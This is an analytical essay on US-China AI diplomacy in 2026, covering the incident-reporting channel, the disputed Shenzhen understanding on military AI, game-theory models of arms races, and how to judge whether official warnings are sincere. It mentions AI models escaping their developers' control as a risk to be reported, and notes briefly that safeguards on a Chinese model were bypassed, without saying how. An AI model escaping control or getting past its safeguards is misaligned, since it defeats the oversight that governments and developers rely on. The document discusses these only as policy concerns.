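During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to resume official talks on AI. The agreement did not commit them to any limits. American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI in September during their regular trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic language. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this the countries' first AI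 dialogue, though their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced something more definite. On 26 September both governments published statements saying that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A day earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, had written that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit.

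The statements agree in substance but use different names for the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and saying both leaders had agreed to use that term. But Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" throughout, and Beijing also stuck to "artificial intelligence" in November. The name matters little unless the two sides start to disagree about what the dialogue covers, which is possible because "super intelligence" might suggest only the most advanced models.

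Neither government defined an "incident". Stan reports that the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, which could include a cyberattack, a model that escapes its developer's control or a drone that fires on the wrong ship. Bessent later said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

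A Chinese commentary suggests that Beijing was thinking mainly about runaway models. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short and that the two sides planned to deal with specific questions in November. The account then listed what they could usefully settle:

- which risks count as major, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control
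- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and with what information
- what happens if one side does not report an incident

The account's examples were models that get out of control or escape, and it did not mention weapons. The list is the account's own suggestion, not an agreed agenda. The suggestion is sensible because without a deadline and a list of reportable incidents, either government could stay silent after an accident and say it had broken no promise.

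China and the United States also agreed to sign a memorandum, separate from the AI channel, on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. China's one-page account had few details. If an autonomous Chinese drone hit an American ship, it isn't obvious whether officials should use the AI channel or the military one, and they could lose time finding out.

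Part of the reluctance came from Washington. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that talks with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position is compatible with a channel for warnings but leaves little room for a treaty on military AI, even if China offered one with a serious definition.

The channel could be a greater burden on China than its general principles are. To use it properly, Chinese officials would have to admit a failure to a rival quickly, perhaps before they understood it themselves. The Americans would also notice if an incident became public and no warning had arrived, so they could judge the channel by its results. Neither government had said by mid-November that the channel was working, so China had yet to bear that burden.

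### Did the November round take place?

It is not clear whether the round took place. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had said the dialogue would be held "by November", and Xinhua said the next round would be in November. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods for testing AI and create the direct channel for alerts. That suggests officials planned to hold it around the time of the meeting between Trump and Xi.

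Xi and Trump met on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI, but the article doesn't mention a round of the dialogue or the channel. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), the announcement of an event on 23 November, still described both as moving forward. A day later, the magazine Caixin ran Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a photo caption saying the next dialogue was due that month.

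By 5 December neither government appears to have published a date, participant list or results for a November round of talks. Officials may have talked privately in Shenzhen, or the round may have been delayed. Either way, there is no public sign that they agreed on what counts as an incident or how soon one side must tell the other about one.

A more optimistic report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), said that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It did not list them, and Xinhua's account of the meeting contains nothing like the phrase, so it would be unwise to count them as a Chinese commitment.

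### What did Xi accept in Shenzhen?

The most important claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted by Lawder and Chiacu). Taken at face value, this would extend the 2024 promise from nuclear weapons to war in general.

It would also be much looser, because Bessent did not define a "major" operation and "involved" is weaker than "in control". A general who orders an attack with a thousand drones is involved in launching it, even if the drones choose every target. Every operation the PLA is likely to plan would meet this standard, so the promise would require almost no change from China. It might not cover small clashes, where an automated weapon seems more likely to start a fight by accident.

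Beijing's account, published by Xinhua, includes Xi's appeal to keep AI under human control, but does not connect it to armed forces or mention any agreement on military decisions. Bessent may have understood Xi's general principle as a military promise. Xi may also have said more in the meeting than Chinese editors published. Bessent had a reason to make the meeting sound productive, since he was presenting the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

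The 2024 nuclear statement and the September 2026 AI channel appeared in both Chinese and American accounts. The Shenzhen understanding did not appear in Chinese accounts, so China could later deny having agreed to it. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish the understanding with the same wording in Chinese and English.

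## Are the warnings sincere, and how do analysts decide?

Some of the warnings are probably sincere, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership can prove it. Analysts disagree about the motives, and public evidence rarely settles the argument because the main explanations predict much the same behaviour. Under any of them, China might warn about military AI, keep building it and prefer limits that require it to give up little.

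### Gregory Allen's judgement in 2019

Allen travelled to China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, heads of military AI research organisations, think tank scholars and executives. In his CNAS report, he took their fears seriously. Many diplomats and PLA scholars told him in private that AI threatened everyone's security, as Fu Ying was saying in public. Some added that accidental escalation was more likely because countries had no clear norms for using AI systems. That September an influential government think tank had also urged Beijing to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries".

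Allen also concluded that most of the leadership saw growing military use of AI as inevitable and was "aggressively pursuing it". China was selling advanced military drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and had said it would export its next stealth drones. Allen thought this conflicted with China's stated wish to avoid an arms race, but he did not conclude that the officials were lying. He wrote that "lamenting arms race dynamics while aggressively participating in them is a common story."

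A leader can sincerely criticize an arms race while expanding his own arsenal, as President Eisenhower appears to have done during the Cold War. In 1953 he gave a famous speech deploring the cost of the arms race. The United States had fewer than 1,500 nuclear warheads that year and roughly 20,000 by 1960. Few historians think his objection to the cost was insincere.

Allen saw China's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons as the strongest sign of insincerity. It was so narrow that he considered a ban based on it "both unnecessary and useless". The definition brought China good publicity for supporting a ban and protected it from accusations of hypocrisy over its own weapons. Allen also had the impression that Chinese AI researchers worried less about the issue than Western ones, but warned that the evidence was limited.

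The definition is good evidence that China did not want to give up weapons it might need. It is weaker evidence about whether Chinese officials were afraid, because a government afraid of falling behind would also avoid restricting its own weapons. Allen's two conclusions are therefore compatible, since officials may have been honest about the danger even if they were cynical about the treaty.

### Fear in a rivalry that neither side can leave

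In a Hoover Institution essay written at about the same time as Allen's report, Elsa Kania described this kind of rivalry as a security dilemma made worse by mistrust. China's progress in battle networks and in weapons that keep American forces at a distance alarmed the Pentagon, which responded with the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain its advantage through learning systems, autonomous weapons and teams of people and machines. PLA strategists studied the plan closely and pushed harder for Chinese innovation. China's national AI plan of 2017 then strengthened calls in Washington for an American one.

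AI makes this cycle harder to stop because it often improves existing weapons in ways that outsiders can't see, so each military may overestimate the other. Kania still thought "arms race" was an inadequate term, since AI has many uses and some could reduce tensions. Better early warning, for example, might make China more confident that it could respond quickly to a nuclear attack. Kania worried less about killer robots than about ordinary errors, including errors in software that only advises commanders. Zhu Qichao, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, had also warned about errors and the speed of AI in war.

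Xiao Qian of Tsinghua gives a Chinese version of the argument in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). Xiao writes that the two countries share many worries, including loss of control over military AI, but that each first asks whether a joint step would help the other side. In Xiao's view, both understand the risks well enough but don't trust each other to show restraint.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, is more optimistic. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a MIRI memo, presents Chinese statements since 2017 as evidence of a consistent willingness to engage on global AI governance. The memo is a useful collection, but MIRI was looking for encouraging statements, so the memo cannot show how typical they are. MIRI also has an interest in finding Beijing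 willing, because its own policy depends on Chinese cooperation. Xiao has an interest too, because the Tsinghua centre does work for Chinese ministries.

Better evidence of fear appeared in September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report, said that Chinese policymakers had mostly worried about problems such as deepfakes and child safety, but that the hacking ability of the best models was changing their minds. Programmers in California had said they used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, the app that most of China uses for messages and payments. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were also preparing for some of the loss-of-control risks that worried American researchers.

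That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke argued in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart, not that AI would kill everyone.

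These fears are credible because they concern the Party's own survival, but they are mostly about hackers and disorder at home. Leaders could have both fears without worrying much about drone swarms. PLA authors' warnings to their own officers about fake data and software that gives users the answers they want are better evidence of worry about AI in battle.

This reading is also logically weak because its supporters can use it to excuse almost anything. They can explain any new weapon as the act of a frightened government, so they need to say in advance what conduct would change their minds.

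### An attempt to hold back the United States

Some American officials and analysts suspect that China uses talk of safety to win concessions while it catches up. Their best evidence comes from the Geneva talks of May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *MAD problem*, a magazine article from May 2026, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety unless Washington first lifted its controls on advanced chips. China's call for countries not to seek "absolute" military advantage also fits this suspicion, since it would mostly restrain the country that is ahead.

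Both accounts of Geneva seem to rely mainly on the American side. Even if they are accurate, a government can bargain over a danger it believes is real. *MAD problem* mentions that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The Chinese government plainly believes in climate change, but it cared more about Taiwan that month. It may likewise have cared more about chips in Geneva.

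China's behaviour in September 2026 is harder to explain if its main aim was to slow the Americans down. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had proposed that developers "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. A government with that aim should have welcomed this, but Beijing rejected American calls to slow development and, in Thorbecke's account, rebuffed what it saw as "fearmongering".

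China may have expected a slowdown to apply to both countries and preserve the American lead. *MAD problem* quotes Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at Carnegie, as saying that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. If so, China wants to catch up more than it wants the United States to stop.

### Messages for foreign audiences

Another view is that the warnings are mainly public relations. The China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, argued that scientists' dismay over Trump's retreat on AI safety did not make Beijing's rhetoric any more sincere. The group had got past a model's safeguards in five minutes, while testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had needed up to seven hours with some models. It asked why a country so fixated on regulating AI was behind on something so basic. That is a fair question about Chinese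 companies, but the test results reveal little about the armed forces.

Xi's two speeches of July 2026 are better evidence. He spoke about human control to foreign guests, but the published account of his remarks on the armed forces does not mention it. The state press also writes some of its criticism for foreigners. In the English-language Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quoted Chinese experts who urged Washington to stop fuelling confrontation. An article like this is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders fear, because its purpose is to criticise American policy.

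Not every message for foreigners is meant to reassure them. Kania noticed that details of the 912 Project, a classified programme to build submarines with AI, had appeared in English-language reporting, and wondered whether this was a deliberate hint about future Chinese capabilities.

Some of the most alarming warnings are in Chinese, which is a problem for this reading. PLA Daily was advising Chinese officers when it warned about sycophantic AI, and the essay on AI escaping human constraints appeared in Qiushi, a journal for Party officials. The writers know that foreign analysts will translate their work, but they are unlikely to have published in these outlets mainly to impress Americans. A government can also believe a message that it chose for its effect abroad.

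### Several Chinese views at once

Allen warned that China's leadership is a large group with diverse views and that any generalisation about it would oversimplify. If so, asking whether "China" is sincere may be the wrong question. Frightened scholars attend the dialogues, diplomats protect the country's freedom to act, and engineers build what the PLA orders, and they may all be sincere.

Chinese writers have published differing views on military AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo's doubts about it were unusual, and Qi Haotian and Sun Chenghao disagree about how quickly the two governments should take up the subject. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that China's AI safety movement was gaining influence but was "still a minority position in Chinese tech policy circles".

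However, disagreement among scholars matters less once Xi has decided something. He has ordered the PLA to develop unmanned intelligent forces, and scholars who doubt the decision cannot reverse it. A survey of Chinese opinion can therefore explain why the statements differ without showing what Xi himself fears.

### Why a government that wants restraint might still build

A simple game shows how Allen could be right that warning about military AI is consistent with building it. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build a certain AI weapon without knowing the other's choice. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for one country, and the other country's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

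| Outcome for one country | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 3 | 4 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It refrains alone | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, if its rival refrains, a country gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If the rival builds, the country gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. Building is better either way, so both countries build and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both refrained. A leader in this position could sincerely say that everyone would be better off without the weapon and still order it, so building it does not show that the leader was insincere.

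This is the prisoner's dilemma that a PLA Daily writer described in 2020. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, uses limits on autonomous weapons as an example, in which a country does worst if it accepts limits while its rival quietly speeds up.

In the second game, mutual restraint is now worth 4, and building alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the builder fears that the weapon will malfunction or provoke a war. Neither country wants to build if the other refrains. But refraining alone is still the worst outcome, so each has to decide how far to trust the other.

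Let *p* be the chance that the other country refrains. Refraining is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 50%, and refraining is better above that. At 70%, refraining is worth 3.1 and building 2.7. At 30%, refraining is worth 1.9 and building 2.3, so a government that sincerely preferred mutual restraint would still build.

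Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of game a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence would be one, because even the winner might lose control of its system or provoke a war. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If racing while the other side refrains is worth 2, and refraining while the other side races is worth 0, then refraining is the better choice once the other side is more than about 11% likely to refrain. Each side needs less trust in the other as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with a race.

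Ordinary military AI is probably closer to the first game. A faulty drone swarm could lose a battle or start a war, but it does not threaten its owner's survival the way a runaway superintelligence might, and the advantage over a rival without military AI could be large. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart. Safety practices may be more promising. *GT-HarmBench* treats their adoption as a stag hunt, a game like the second one.

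*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race towards superintelligence, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are almost level and fear a rival's lead more than a catastrophe, both race. If they fear catastrophe more, a mutual pause becomes possible, though each still needs to trust the other. If they fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In this model, a government can sincerely fear AI and still race because it fears its rival's lead more.

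### Why words cannot show which game China is playing

In both games, a country does better when its rival refrains. A country that builds then gets 4 instead of 2 in the first game and 3 instead of 2 in the second. Chinese leaders therefore gain by persuading Washington to hold back, whichever game they think they are in and whatever they intend to build. They lose almost nothing by warning about an arms race, and the warning might help, so outsiders should expect to hear it either way.

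The political scientist Kai Quek writes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know or want if others know they have a reason to bluff. The usual solution is a costly signal, an act that would leave a bluffer so much worse off that only someone sincere is likely to do it. A CSET brief applies four kinds of costly signal to AI in general, and each has a possible Chinese military version.

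| Kind of signal | When the government pays | What China could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | Ratify a ban that covers weapons able to choose their own targets |
| Sunk cost | At the start, with no refund | Cancel an advanced weapon and destroy the prototypes in front of foreign observers |
| Installment cost | Again and again, for as long as the promise lasts | Let foreign observers attend its drone exercises every year |
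| Reducible cost | At the start, but it can recover some of the money by acting as promised | Pay for targeting software that explains its choices, and use it to prevent mistakes |

Some of these steps would be more convincing than others. Ratifying a ban means little if nobody can detect a violation, and a government that was bluffing would willingly cancel a weapon that didn't work. Regular access for observers is harder to fake because each visit could expose a lie. China has made a real sacrifice before, when it joined the protocol on blinding lasers although a Chinese company was marketing one.

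The absence of such acts is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. Inspections can expose secrets, so even an honest government might refuse them, especially if it thought it was the weaker side. Katzke and Futerman cite researchers who consider this risk of exposure the main reason arms control is so rare.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests an easier test. The Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, but a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Diplomats who have only memorised a sentence about human control would struggle to improvise a method for testing a dangerous model. This test shows how well officials understand a risk rather than what they intend to do about it. The delegation China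 sent to Geneva in 2024 would probably have done badly, so the choice of experts for the new dialogue will be informative.

### Eight experts and one readout

After Xi's study session on AI in April 2025, DigiChina asked specialists what the official summary meant. Eight people sent seven replies.

| Contributor | Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kristy Loke | China wants to win by using AI widely, not by reaching human-level AI first | The emphasis on applications |
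| Paul Triolo | Beijing sees falling behind as an existential threat, so it is "game on for AI supremacy" | The call to master chips and basic software |
| Helen Toner | The message has hardly changed | No mention of language models or superintelligence, and a lecturer from an older branch of AI |
| Johanna Costigan | Beijing would accept human-level AI if it were useful and had basic safeguards | The phrase "paradigm shift" |
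| Scott Singer | Xi is taking risks more seriously, and new rules are imminent | "Unprecedented risks" and the proposed warning systems |
| Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou | Xi is giving more emphasis to an existing safety policy | The same passage, compared with older documents |
| Kevin Neville | China is reacting to pressures that every government faces | The language of self-reliance |

Singer read the paragraph differently from Wagner and Zhou because they compared it with different things. Singer called it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. Wagner and Zhou agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new, but they had found similar warning systems in a February 2025 emergency plan and 2021 ethics guidelines. They also pointed out that Xi had not named any specific risk. Their comparison better explains what was new in the policy, though Singer's is useful for judging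 the change in tone.

Toner's conclusion depends partly on what the summary left out, which is risky because its editors may have cut the missing material. Toner acknowledged that the text was only a brief glimpse of the Party's thinking. Xi warned about loss of control over AI in July 2026, which fits Singer's reading a little better. But the models had become much more capable in the 15 months since April 2025, so the warning doesn't show what Xi feared then.

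Loke and Triolo disagree about the kind of competition China is in, and the readout doesn't show who is right. It also contains nothing about the armed forces, and none of the eight mentioned the PLA. Anyone who quotes the passage on "unprecedented risks" as a warning about AI in war is reading that into the text.

### Common mistakes in reading Chinese statements

One mistake is to treat a minor speaker as the voice of the state. In 2020, a PLA Daily writer predicted that human supervision might disappear. The writer was describing a danger and had no power to make it happen, so reporting this as a Chinese plan to remove humans from command would misrepresent both the writer's authority and the meaning. Even a careful analyst like Allen presented the Norinco executive Zeng Yi's speech as setting out the expectations of the company "(and China's)", although Zeng could speak only for the company.

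English translations cause other errors. In 2018 and again in 2025, Xi said that AI should be 安全、可靠、可控. DigiChina translated 安全 as "secure" in 2018, while the 2025 translation used "safe". The Chinese words were identical, but someone who compared only the English texts might conclude that Xi had moved from national security to AI safety. Allen found that Chinese government organisations routinely translated American reports on AI, and he urged the US government to become as good at translating Chinese ones.

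Even a correct translation can mislead if the two sides use a word differently. According to the China Media Project, China's internet regulator has issued "AI safety" standards that also include rules that maintain the Party's control of information. An American who hears a Chinese official promise safer AI may be thinking of accidents, while the official is also thinking of censorship.

Analysts also tend to assume that the other side thinks as they do. After AlphaGo's victory, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google's DeepMind as part of American state power. Patell and Guest (2026) use this example in *Demonstrating Restraint* to show that a foreign government may overestimate how close American companies are to Washington. The Chinese researchers' assumption is understandable, because the Party can demand a company's help in China.

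Americans make the same kind of mistake when they assume that Beijing must be racing to superintelligence because Silicon Valley is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving that way, at least in public. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American-linked actors almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. There is some evidence of a race, since Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though this is a company's plan and not the state's. The paper's finding also doesn't extend to drones or command software, which Xi has openly told the PLA to develop.

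According to Xiao, Western officials tend to think that rules and transparency gradually create trust, whereas Chinese officials more often want trust before they accept the rules. This difference could easily mislead both sides. An American may take a Chinese refusal of inspections as proof of bad faith, while a Chinese official may think the demand for inspections shows that the Americans are not ready to cooperate. Xiao's distinction is plausible, but a government with something to hide could also use it as an excuse.

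### The same tests applied to Washington

American statements are no easier to interpret. President Trump, the highest-ranking American speaker, has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But he also let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. A Chinese analyst who looked only at the slogans would overestimate how single-mindedly the US government is racing.

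The speaker's rank also matters, because a Chinese think tank does not speak for the Politburo. Similarly, in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. Its report is not American policy, since the commission advises Congress and cannot start such a programme.

The heads of American AI companies also warn of disaster while they race to build the technology. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that they often blame China for the race, although the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. They might be sincere, but they also have a commercial reason to describe their products as powerful and China as the alternative.

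Chinese officers distrust American principles for much the same reason that Americans distrust China's treaty proposal. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) draws on conversations with retired Chinese military leaders, who regarded the Pentagon's principles for "responsible AI" as a bad-faith way of avoiding negotiations on autonomous weapons. American observers pointed to China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons and doubted that Beijing was serious about the negotiations. Each side had noticed that the other could follow its own preferred rules while giving up little. Chinese sceptics can now also point to the 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which Washington voted against and on which China abstained.

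A sincere American promise would also be hard to believe. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was far ahead and then break its promise, so the penalty for breaking it would have to outweigh what could be an enormous gain. Leaders are also replaced, and having so much power might change even one who made the promise sincerely. The same objections apply to a promise from Xi.

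Some Americans openly describe safety talks as a way to gain an advantage. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that talks help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and perhaps "how to exploit" them. *MAD problem* reports that some people in China suspect that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets. But Chu held the embassy post from 2005 to 2010 and no longer speaks for the government. A Chinese analyst who presented her remark as American policy would be making the same mistake as an American who presents a retired PLA officer's views as Beijing's.
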